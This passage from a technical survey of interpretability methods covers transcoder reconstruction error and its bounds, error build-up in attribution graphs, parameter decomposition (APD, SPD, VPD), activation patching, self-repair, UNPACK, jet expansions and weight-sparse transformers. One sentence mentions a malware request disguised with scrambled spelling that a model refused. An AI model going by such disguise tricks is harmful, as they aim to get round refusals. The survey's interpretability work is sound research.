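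*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies the same two replacements to a chess-playing model and reports how well they reconstruct each layer. The average length of the error was below 30% of the average length of the output in every module, and the explained variance was above 0.6. Lorsa did worst in the middle layers.

These two figures are closer than they sound. Explained variance leaves out the average output, which a layer can reproduce with a constant. If outputs have a mean squared length of 100, with 77.5 from the average vector and 22.5 from the variation around it, an error with a squared length of 9 is 30% of the output's length but 40% of the variance, so the explained variance is 0.6. Explained variance is the more relevant figure here because explaining a particular move depends on what varies between board positions, and a value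 of 0.6 in the worst modules leaves a lot unexplained.

### What can be proved about a replacement

All these figures are averages over ordinary inputs, and a replacement could do much worse on an unusual one. Ladner and Althoff therefore looked for guarantees. They start with a sentence, allow synonyms for each word, and enclose the resulting vectors at layer $k$ in a continuous set $\mathcal{H}_k$. A transcoder is $\delta$-equivalent to the MLP on this set if

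$$\lVert m_k(x) - TC_k(x) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{H}_k$$

which means that no coordinate of the two outputs ever differs by more than $\delta$. For an SAE, the difference is between the stream and its reconstruction. A program called a neural network verifier proves an upper bound on the worst difference, and a search for bad inputs gives a lower bound. If the search finds a difference of 0.4 and the verifier proves that none exceeds 0.9, the true worst case lies between them.

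On GPT-2, they obtained such bounds for SAEs and transcoders at every layer. The proven bound for the layer 1 SAE was below 1, but substituting synonyms can change the residual stream by about as much. The gap was generally larger for transcoders, which must reproduce a computation and not just a vector.

Both bounds rose with depth, so the verifier's weakness does not fully explain the increase. Ladner and Althoff conclude that replacements in later layers are less faithful, perhaps too unfaithful to interpret. However, $\delta$ is an absolute difference, and GPT-2's residual stream grows rapidly in length from layer to layer, as Ameisen and colleagues note. An error of 2 matters less in a stream ten times as long, so the rising bounds alone do not show that the relative error grows.

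They then fine-tuned the layer 6 SAE with a loss that penalises the size of the whole set of possible errors. This lowered the proven bound by about 90% and left an average of 13.9 latents active, 81% fewer than before. Yet they could prove for only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active latents that they would stay in the top 20 under every allowed change, though more may stay in practice. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number mostly to the language model, whose own predictions are unstable under such changes.

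The proofs cover one layer at a time. To extend them to a whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block separately and checking that all its possible outputs lie inside the set assumed for the next block. Their sets are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6. Attribution graphs use several replacements in sequence, and no guarantee covers that yet.

### How errors add up

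Without error nodes, each transcoder receives inputs that earlier replacements have distorted and that differ from anything in its training data. This helps explain why replacing every MLP in the 18-layer model changed the most likely next token on half of the test prompts.

Error nodes remove the discrepancy on the original prompt, but it returns as soon as a researcher changes something. For example, in a model with three layers that each double their input, an input of 1 produces 2, 4 and 8. If the transcoders multiply by 1.8 instead, error nodes of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 make the replacement exact. If a researcher then changes the input to 0, the model gives 0 at every layer, but the error nodes stay constant, so the replacement gives 0.2, 0.76 and about 2.17. These discrepancies are 10%, 19% and 27% of the original layer outputs.

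Ameisen and colleagues saw this growth. One layer after a change to a latent, the normalised squared error between the real and predicted effects was already about 0.4. Over further layers, the predicted direction gradually became less accurate, while the predicted size became badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. They suspect the fixed normalisation divisors are the cause, because in the original model a larger stream raises the divisor, which limits the effect.

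Errors also limit how far back one can trace an output on the unchanged prompt. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from tokens and latents instead of error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that leads all the way back to the prompt's tokens. For "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

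| Replacement for the MLPs | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs lose almost the same share at each step, but paths in the per-layer graph are longer, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 2.3. These averages may not be exact for this prompt, but they give values close to the measured scores: 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. Path length therefore matters as much as the quality of each replacement.

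Cross-layer transcoders do not always help this much. On 100 prompts with Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues found that their best cross-layer version beat per-layer transcoders with the same number of active latents by only 0.04 in replacement score and 0.008 in completeness. A cross-layer transcoder can also shorten a path by skipping steps the model performs, so a higher replacement score does not mean that the graph is more faithful.

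Adding replacements for attention makes paths longer again. If a transcoder latent and a Lorsa head each get 80% of their input from known sources, then 64% of the input can be traced along a path through one of each, and 26% along a path through three of each. A complete replacement model explains a kind of step that earlier graphs omitted, but leaves more of the input along the path unexplained. Reconstruction figures for single layers are not enough to tell whether this tradeoff is worthwhile. We would need to compare replacement scores and intervention results on the same prompts, with and without Lorsa.

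The errors are also spread unevenly over prompts. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused. This is a problem for safety work, where unusual prompts are often the ones that matter. Circuits made of SAE latents have a similar weakness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and that removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model.

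Using the model's own neurons as nodes would avoid reconstruction error. A graph that includes every neuron has a replacement score of 1, but its size makes it hard to use. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared smaller graphs, with 10 to 100 active units per token, on 30 prompts. The published Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than MLPs cut down to their most active neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

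## Parameter decomposition: one method for every weight matrix

A transcoder or a replacement attention layer is a separate network trained to imitate the original, so it can produce the right outputs through a different computation. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by splitting the model's own weight matrices into parts that add up to the original weights. Switching off some parts leaves a reduced version of the same model, with the same neurons and softmax.

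The method applies alike to MLPs and attention because both use their weights in the same way. The matrices $W_{in}$, $W_{out}$, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ each multiply a vector, and any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^T, \qquad Wx = \sum_c (v_c \cdot x)\, u_c$$

Each piece, called a parameter subcomponent, takes the dot product of the input with $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by the result. In $W_{in}$, $u_c$ is a pattern of inputs to the neurons, and in $W_K$ it is a contribution to the keys of every head in the layer.

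Many different sets of pieces satisfy this equation. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix equals $aa^T + bb^T$ for any two perpendicular unit vectors $a$ and $b$. Researchers therefore look for a set in which only a few pieces matter on any one text.

### From whole-model components to rank-one pieces

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. APD treats all the model's weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of components with the same number of entries, so a component can span many neurons and several layers. Braun and colleagues argue that if a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, a single direction in weight space carries this fact. Removing that direction from the weights should change the output only on texts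 that use the fact.

APD trains the components to meet three conditions. They must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any input, and each should span few layers and have low rank. On each input, the method uses derivatives to estimate how much each component affects the model's output, then trains the top $k$ to reproduce that output. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, including one that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

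APD is impractical for larger models because each component takes as much memory as the model itself. It also works only for a narrow range of $k$, and the derivatives it relies on are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addresses all three problems. It splits each matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which take far less memory, and leaves grouping them into larger components for later. Instead of derivatives and a fixed $k$, it uses a small trained network to predict how much each subcomponent matters on an input. It tests these predictions during training by removing random amounts of the subcomponents that supposedly don't matter.

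SPD recovered the known mechanisms in the toy models used for APD and in two harder ones. Other researchers applied it to a toy model of induction and to one layer of GPT-2 small, but nobody had used it on a whole language model. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire and the research programme MATS decomposed one with a stricter successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, their paper, also provided the evidence cited earlier in this report that one attention rule can span several heads.

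### How VPD works

VPD trains the subcomponents and the network that predicts their importance together, while the original model stays fixed. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Write every weight matrix as the sum of its subcomponents plus a remainder $\Delta$, so that the total is always exact.
2. Run the original model on some text and record the vector that enters each matrix.
3. Feed these vectors to the causal importance function, a separate transformer. For every subcomponent at every token position, it outputs a number $g$ between 0 (not needed) and 1 (needed in full).
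4. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask $m$ between $g$ and 1, and run the model with the resulting weights.
5. Compare the two sets of predictions, then adjust the subcomponents and the causal importance function to bring them closer.

The mask is

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

A subcomponent with $g = 1$ always stays at full strength. One with $g = 0$ can take any strength, and one with $g = 0.2$ can be reduced to a fifth of its strength but no further. The remainder $\Delta$ always has $g = 0$, so the model should work with or without it.

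VPD chooses $r$ in two ways. One set of masks is random. For the other, a second optimiser, the adversary, adjusts $r$ to make the predictions as wrong as possible. The total loss has five terms:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Different predictions under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Different predictions under the adversary's masks |
| Importance minimality | Large values of $g$, summed over subcomponents and tokens |
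| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are needed on many tokens |
| Remainder size | Large entries in $\Delta$ |

The frequency term is there because a single rank-one subcomponent can combine two unrelated jobs, for instance one when $v_c \cdot x$ is positive and another when it is negative. If $s_c$ is the subcomponent's total importance over a batch of text, the term is proportional to

$$\sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$$

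A subcomponent that is fully needed on six tokens adds $6\log_2 7 \approx 16.8$. Two subcomponents that are each fully needed on three tokens add 12 in total, so training favours the split. The importance term alone would not favour it, because the total importance is 6 either way. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this is the best measure of simplicity, and they say no general measure exists.

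### Why any combination must be removable

Suppose subcomponent A raises the logit of "are" by 3 on some text, and B lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all supposedly unneeded subcomponents at once would pass a decomposition that marks both as unneeded. But removing only B raises the logit by 3, and halving only A lowers it by 1.5. VPD samples such combinations, so both must be marked as needed. This is more accurate, because the model does compute both effects, even though they cancel.

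The same requirement makes it hard for a decomposition to memorise its training data. Take a matrix that copies any two-dimensional vector unchanged, and two training inputs, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. A false decomposition could have a separate subcomponent for each input, $x_1x_1^T$ and $x_2x_2^T$, and mark only the matching one as needed. On $x_1$, the first subcomponent alone gives (1, 0), which is correct. But including the second must not change that output, and it adds (0.36, 0.48), which makes the output too long and points it in the wrong direction.

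If the requirement holds, researchers can also combine explanations of single texts. If one set of subcomponents is enough for one text and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together are enough for both, because adding unneeded subcomponents does no harm. Researchers could in principle build up an account of the whole model from individual texts.

Random masks are a weak test of the requirement. Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents each change a logit by 0.1, half upwards and half downwards. With all of them present, the changes cancel. With random masks, they typically add up to a total change of about 0.3 in either direction. An adversary that keeps the upward changes and removes the others produces a total of 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial loss, an adversary could find masks that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

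However, the same example shows that the adversarial test can be too strict. In a model with superposition, unused circuits always add a little interference, and an adversary can pick out the parts that point the same way, so that they add up. Few people would say that the model uses those circuits. To limit this during evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use one set of masks for a batch of texts, so it cannot tune them to the interference on a single text. During training, the adversary keeps its masks from one batch to the next and adjusts them only slightly each time. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how robust a decomposition should be.

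### Results on a four-layer model

The model has 67 million parameters and was trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. VPD split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 of these ended up with appreciable importance, and an average of 205 were needed at each token position. The table shows the model's prediction loss with different versions of the weights. The last column shows the fraction of its training compute that the original model had used when it had the same loss.

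| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with $g > 0$ | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with $g > 0.5$ | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents add up to nearly the whole model, but keeping only the 205 that count as needed raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model reached 2.94 after an eighth of its training, so some of what it learned later must lie in subcomponents marked as unneeded.

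The decomposition does worse on the adversarial test. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero when they are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives 67. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore ruins the model's predictions, although finding those combinations takes an extended search. Some of the divergence may come from the interference that an adversary can always exploit, but Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make the decomposition much more robust.

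In a test of whether the subcomponents are interpretable, a language model was given several texts on which a subcomponent was needed and one on which it was not, and had to pick the odd one out. With importance values below 0.1 discarded, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way.

### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, but only on the MLPs, because transcoders cannot replace attention. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active units. Units are hard to count fairly because a cross-layer latent writes to several layers, while each MLP has two matrices for VPD to split. The loss rose less with VPD under all three ways of counting they tried.

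But VPD is trained on the model's final predictions, whereas transcoders are usually trained to match each MLP's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on final predictions too, VPD's advantage disappeared. Per-layer transcoders with 16 active latents raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

These better transcoders worked only under the conditions they were trained for. The table shows the rise in loss when each transcoder received the original model's activations as input, and when it received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders.

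| Method | Original inputs | Inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | As low as 0.18 | About 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | About 1.6 to 2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| VPD | About 0.32 to 0.42 | About 0.32 to 0.42 |

A transcoder that copied its MLP faithfully would do about equally well in both columns. Transcoders trained on inputs with errors seem instead to have learned to correct for one another's mistakes, which the original MLPs don't do. VPD's stability is evidence that its subcomponents are closer to the model's own computation. But VPD also had an advantage in training, because its masks expose it to conditions like those in both columns, while no transcoder in the comparison trained on a mixture of the two.

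### More capacity without more splitting

VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks broad latents into narrower ones. Bushnaq and colleagues trained four versions with half to four times the original number of subcomponents. In each version, about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens. Reconstruction quality and sparsity were also about the same across versions. By contrast, the number of active transcoder latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

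A second test measured the share of units in a small dictionary that closely match more than one unit in a larger one. The share was 57% for per-layer transcoder latents and 2.7% for VPD subcomponents. The low VPD figure is weaker evidence than the flat count of active subcomponents, because VPD subcomponents from different runs often have no close match at all.

The lack of close matches between runs is itself a weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and paired each vector with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the read vectors $v_c$ and 0.48 for the write vectors $u_c$, but only 0.28 for whole subcomponents, which match only if both vectors do. Untrained subcomponents scored about 0.13 on each vector and 0.01 as a whole, so the trained runs do share some structure. Per-layer transcoders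 trained in the usual way reached 0.81, but those trained on final predictions reached only 0.44.

Two runs of VPD therefore give noticeably different lists of parts for the same weights. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a VPD subcomponent is part of one valid description of the model, and other analyses might not find it.

### Attention as pairs of subcomponents

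VPD's clearest advantage over other methods is that it splits attention matrices without treating the head as a unit. An attention score is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents, as in the earlier examples from this model's second layer. In head $h$, the query subcomponent writes the vector $u_c^h$ and the key subcomponent writes $u_{c'}^h$. Ignoring rotary encoding, the dot product of these vectors measures how strongly the pair interacts in that head. If the query vectors in two heads are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the corresponding key vectors are $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$, the interactions are 2 and 3, so the pair implements the same rule in both heads. In a third head where the two vectors are perpendicular, the pair has no effect.

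The query-key pair behind the shared attention to recent tokens explains only part of what these heads do. Even the head that attends most strongly to the previous token gives it only about 60% of its attention on average. The same query subcomponent also interacts with a second key subcomponent, which is needed on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This second pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. One head attends to boundaries many tokens back, while others attend only to nearby ones. A description of the query subcomponent alone would miss this behaviour, because each attention rule depends on both subcomponents in a pair.

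The pairs also explain when the query subcomponent that links verbs to an earlier "it" is needed. It is usually needed in "it is" and "there is" but not in "she is", although $v_c \cdot x$ is large in all three. The two key subcomponents it mainly pairs with respond to words such as "it" and "there", so without such a word earlier in the text, the query has little to match.

Finding out what the heads copy takes a separate analysis. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for value subcomponents that tend to be needed at the same tokens as a given key subcomponent. For the boundary rule, these value subcomponents mostly respond to punctuation and formatting. This suggests what information the heads move, but the evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not trace how later layers use that information.

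### A pronoun in 6 subcomponents or 150

In the text "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and computed new importance values for this prompt, aiming to predict "her" from as few subcomponents as possible.

When they tested each candidate set only by removing everything outside it, they were left with six subcomponents, which form two paths. In one, the last layer's attention carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost". The other starts at "lost" and favours object pronouns through an MLP. The six alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does.

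With adversarial masks, however, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005. The six subcomponents are enough to produce the word when everything else is off, but they do not account for what the rest of the model does. When the search used adversarial masks, 150 subcomponents remained. Many of the extra ones presumably suppress other predictions. Even this larger set is incomplete, since adversarial masks lower its probability for "her" from almost 1, when the set is used alone, to 0.443.

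In a second example, the model has to close the bracket in "<u,v". Removing the relevant attention output subcomponents in the second layer cuts the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so they matter. But removing the same subcomponents from the graph and switching off everything outside it leaves the probability near 1.

Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the work on circuits, because researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything outside it at once. The examples support that concern, but the search also rewarded any increase in the probability of the right word, even above the probability the full model gave it. A search that had to match the model's full set of probabilities might not have stopped at six.

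### Editing one subcomponent

Subcomponents are parts of the weights, so researchers can edit the model by changing them. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent in the third layer's $W_{out}$ that is needed at the start of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write vector with one that promotes "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter, a small addition to the same matrix, to do the same job. With 947 examples, the adapter caused fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near emoticons and across the dataset. With only 10 examples, it did better than the edit near emoticons but not across the dataset. They acknowledge that they picked a task for which the model had unusually specific subcomponents.

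### How general the method is

VPD is the only method described so far that uses one training procedure for every attention and MLP matrix. The evidence for it comes mainly from one small model, and it needs a lot of compute. Judging by its published dimensions, the causal importance function has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being analysed. By a rough estimate, multiplying parameters by training tokens, training this function took twice as much compute as training the model. Researchers can use ablations to check whether the function's values are right, but they can't tell from the function why a subcomponent is needed on a given text.

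*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) trains VPD and variants of it on larger models, namely GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, with two billion tokens of text and an average of 32 active subcomponents. Its causal importance functions are much narrower than the original one, and in one experiment a single function covers the whole of GPT-2 small. VPD can therefore run on parts of models about a hundred times larger than the first model it was used on. But to decompose a large model in full, it would also have to pass the adversarial test, which was already difficult with four layers.

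Even in the small model, VPD left out the embedding matrix, which also serves as the unembedding and holds about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters. This omission matters less than one might expect from the matrix's size, because each row already belongs to a known token.

The nonlinearities are a more serious gap. In the earlier example of a neuron that computes ReLU($x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$), the weights form a single subcomponent that reads the direction (1, 1). At the input (1, 0), the neuron outputs 0 with or without this subcomponent, so the subcomponent is not needed. At (1, 1), the subcomponent is needed because the neuron outputs 0.5 with it and 0 without it. The importance values therefore suggest an AND, but the rule comes from the threshold and the ReLU, which VPD does not split. In a real MLP, each subcomponent of $W_{in}$ feeds many neurons, and each subcomponent of $W_{out}$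 reads from many neurons.

Bushnaq and colleagues connect subcomponents across layers by multiplying activations by derivatives, as other attribution methods do. They stress that the resulting graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a text, but not the function that relates them. Their early measurements suggest that subcomponents interact at neurons more simply than they might have, which would make these functions easier to find.

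VPD leaves a similar gap in attention. It splits the four matrices into subcomponents, but researchers still have to pair queries with keys, account for how positions compete in the softmax, and work out separately what the values carry. The method for grouping subcomponents into larger components does not help, because it can only group subcomponents that are needed at the same position, and the relevant query and key subcomponents in an induction head may never be needed at the same position.

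The residual stream has no weights, so VPD has nothing to decompose there. VPD does provide the directions that each matrix reads from the stream and writes to it, and $v_c \cdot x$ measures how much of a given direction is present. But the model may not use that information even when the value is large, as the "she is" example showed. The reconstruction losses compare only final predictions, so training doesn't require the masked model to reproduce the stream. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this a strength, because some of the stream's contents are interference that doesn't affect the output. However, VPD can therefore match the model's predictions without fully describing what the stream contains at any position.

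## Other methods that apply to every part

Besides decomposing the weights, researchers can study all the parts at once by intervening on activations, writing attention and MLPs as one formula, or training a new model whose parts are easy to interpret.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to measure how much it affects the output. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet" (the clean prompt) and "The key to the cabinet" (the corrupted prompt). They also choose a metric $M$, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". They run the model on the corrupted prompt, replace one activation with its value from the clean run, and record how much $M$ changes. The activation can be a head's output, a neuron, an SAE latent or the whole residual stream at one position.

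Suppose a head writes an amount $a$ along a "plural subject" direction at "cabinet", with $a = 0$ on the corrupted prompt and $a = 2$ on the clean one. With everything else as in the corrupted run, the later layers produce

$$M(a) = a + a^2 - 1$$

where the squared term could come from a gated neuron whose two read vectors both detect $a$. The patch raises $M$ from −1 to 5. If $M$ is 7 on the clean prompt, this head accounts for 6 of the 8 points between the prompts, or 75%.

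Exact patching needs a separate run for every activation, which takes too long in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass by multiplying each activation's change $\delta$ by the derivative of $M$. In the example, the derivative at $a = 0$ is 1, so the estimate is 2, a third of the true effect.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

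$$\text{true effect} - \text{estimate} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. Here $H$ is 2, so the correction is 4 and the corrected estimate is exactly 6. The correction takes one more backward pass per component. Dividing it by the original estimate gives a warning sign, and a ratio near or above 1 (here it is 2) means that the estimate is unreliable. On Llama-3.1-8B, correcting in five small steps cut the error by up to 82%. The curvature comes mostly from how later layers respond. A correction based only on the patched neuron's own activation function gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

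The softmax makes attention a difficult case. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.01, a rise of about 4.6 brings the weight to 0.5, but a linear estimate from the derivative at the starting point gives only 0.06.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) cautions that accurate estimates for single components do not imply that a circuit built from them is faithful. If a later neuron needs signals from two heads, patching both may change the answer even though patching either one alone changes nothing. Even exact measurements of each head's individual effect would miss this interaction.

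Patching works at any site because it treats each part as a black box. The 6 points in the example show that the head matters for the choice between "are" and "is". They don't show where the head attends, what it copies, or that a later neuron squares the result. Researchers can narrow this down by patching only the head's queries or only its values, but they need a hypothesis about the mechanism to choose the prompts.

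### Self-repair

Removing a part also changes what later parts do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another layer compensated. Researchers call this the hydra effect or self-repair. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might encourage backups.

Self-repair makes important parts look unimportant. If a head adds 3 to a logit, and a later layer adds 2 more than usual when the head is missing, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 1. A researcher could then conclude that the head matters little and that the later layer has a role it does not have in the intact model.

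Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later parts are not reacting to damage. In the intact model, they already push against the signal, and they push less when it weakens. The researchers call such parts counterweights. They studied four models that judged statements true or false, where one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They set the signal in these neurons to different strengths $\lambda$, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the value from the opposite statement), and measured how much each later part $r$ supported the right verdict:

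$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

If $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −3, the part normally contributes −2, but it contributes 1 when the signal is gone. An ablation would raise its contribution by 3, which looks like repair even though neither coefficient has changed.

The researchers tested 81 later neurons and other directions, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 passed the signal on. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well. However, the researchers had selected candidates that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Rushing and Nanda had earlier concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Results from one true-or-false task and one known circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven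 of ten heads fitted the rule, are not enough to overturn that conclusion.

In the equation, $\lambda$ depends on whether a neuron is set to zero or to its average, so two researchers who ablate the same neuron in different ways can measure different amounts of compensation.

### One formula for attention and MLPs

Geva and colleagues described an MLP as a memory with a key and a value for each neuron. Attention has the same form. Both compute scores, turn them into weights, and add up values multiplied by those weights. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) build an attribution method, UNPACK, on this shared form.

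| | Attention head at position $i$ | MLP at position $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $\sum_{j \le i} \text{softmax}(s_i)_j\, W_O W_V x_j$ | $\sum_n f(s_n)\, w_{out,n}$ |
| Score | $s_{ij} = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j / \sqrt{d_{head}}$ | $s_n = w_{in,n} \cdot x_i$ |
| Sum runs over | Positions | Neurons |
| Values | Depend on the text | Fixed by the weights |

UNPACK traces credit for a logit backwards through attention and MLP layers. It can do this because every score is a sum of contributions from the components that wrote to the stream, provided that one side of the attention score stays fixed. It starts with each component's direct effect on the logit, divides that credit among the values the component added, and passes each share to the earlier components that raised the corresponding score. For example, if a neuron has a credit of 6 and a score of 3, with 2 of the score coming from a head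 and 1 from the embedding, the head gets a credit of 4 and the embedding gets 2. UNPACK repeats this process until all the credit reaches the input tokens. It needs one run of the model and no derivatives, interventions or trained dictionaries.

Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on GPT-2 small with prompts like the earlier one about Mary and John, where the model should give the name that appears only once. The right name received the most credit on 97 of 100 prompts. Some of this result only reflects copying, so they also traced the credit for the wrong name, which appears twice. The first mention received a credit of 22%, but the second received only 7%, about as much as an unrelated name. This fits the known circuit, in which the second mention triggers heads that suppress the repeated name. UNPACK also recovered three known connections between heads.

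The two formulas differ because attention uses a softmax, which ignores any constant added to every score. A component that adds 3 to every score changes no attention weights, but adding 3 to every neuron's input could switch on every neuron in an MLP. UNPACK therefore measures a component's influence on attention by the standard deviation of its contributions, and its influence on an MLP by their L2 norm. For contributions of (3, 3), the standard deviation is 0 and the norm is about 4.24.

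An attention head also draws on two positions, while an MLP uses one. Credit can flow back through the head's queries, keys or values, and UNPACK gives each route a third by convention. The choice of routes affects the results. When UNPACK followed only the keys, the right name outranked the first mention of the wrong one on 55 to 78% of prompts, compared with 99% when it followed all three. Gated MLPs would need a further rule, such as the equal split that RelP uses.

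UNPACK divides the credit for one run and does not predict what would happen if something changed. Like the derivatives that link latents, it would not reveal that the "river bank" neuron computes an AND. It has been tried only on this name task. On an unfamiliar task, MLPs and early heads could rank highly just because many paths pass through them.

### Jet expansions

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, also treat all layers alike, but they rewrite the whole model instead of tracing one output. If a model had two linear blocks, $A_1$ and $A_2$, it would multiply out exactly:

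$$W_U(I+A_2)(I+A_1)W_E = W_U W_E + W_U A_1 W_E + W_U A_2 W_E + W_U A_2 A_1 W_E$$

Each term is a path that passes through some blocks and skips the others. With $L$ blocks there are $2^L$ paths, or 4,096 for GPT-2 small.

Real blocks are nonlinear, so their response to a sum is not the sum of their responses. Jet expansions approximate it with jets, which are Taylor series cut off after $k$ derivatives. If $J^k f(x_1)$ is the series around $x_1$, then

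$$f(x_1 + x_2) \approx w_1\, J^k f(x_1)(x_1+x_2) + w_2\, J^k f(x_2)(x_1+x_2)$$

with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Take a ReLU with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = -1$, whose output is 2. The first-order series around 3 gives 2, and the series around −1 gives 0, so weights of 1 and 0 are exact. Equal weights give 1 and leave a remainder of 1. If $x_2$ is −4 instead, the output is 0, and the exact weights are 0 and 1. The best weights therefore depend on the input.

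The logit lens is a special case that expands the final readout around an intermediate state and keeps only the first term. Researchers can use other paths to extract statistics about which words follow one another, without running the model on a body of text. In the OLMo models, for example, they found that training first promoted the pair "at least" and later suppressed it.

The remainder was often small in these experiments, but adding derivatives does not guarantee that it shrinks, because researchers choose the points to expand around. A jet expansion separates the paths through the model, but each path still runs through complete attention layers and MLPs, and the expansion does not explain what those layers do.

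### Models with mostly zero weights

All the methods so far try to explain models that are hard to interpret after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead train models in which each unit has only a few connections. After every training step, they keep the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with all weights in use and gradually keep fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models.

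This gives every part the same kind of unit, a single channel or neuron. Even the residual stream gets a privileged basis, because rotating it would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything outside it at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss.

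The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP read the opening mark. One detects any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

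Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is stronger evidence that the researchers understand the circuit than finding a small circuit alone.

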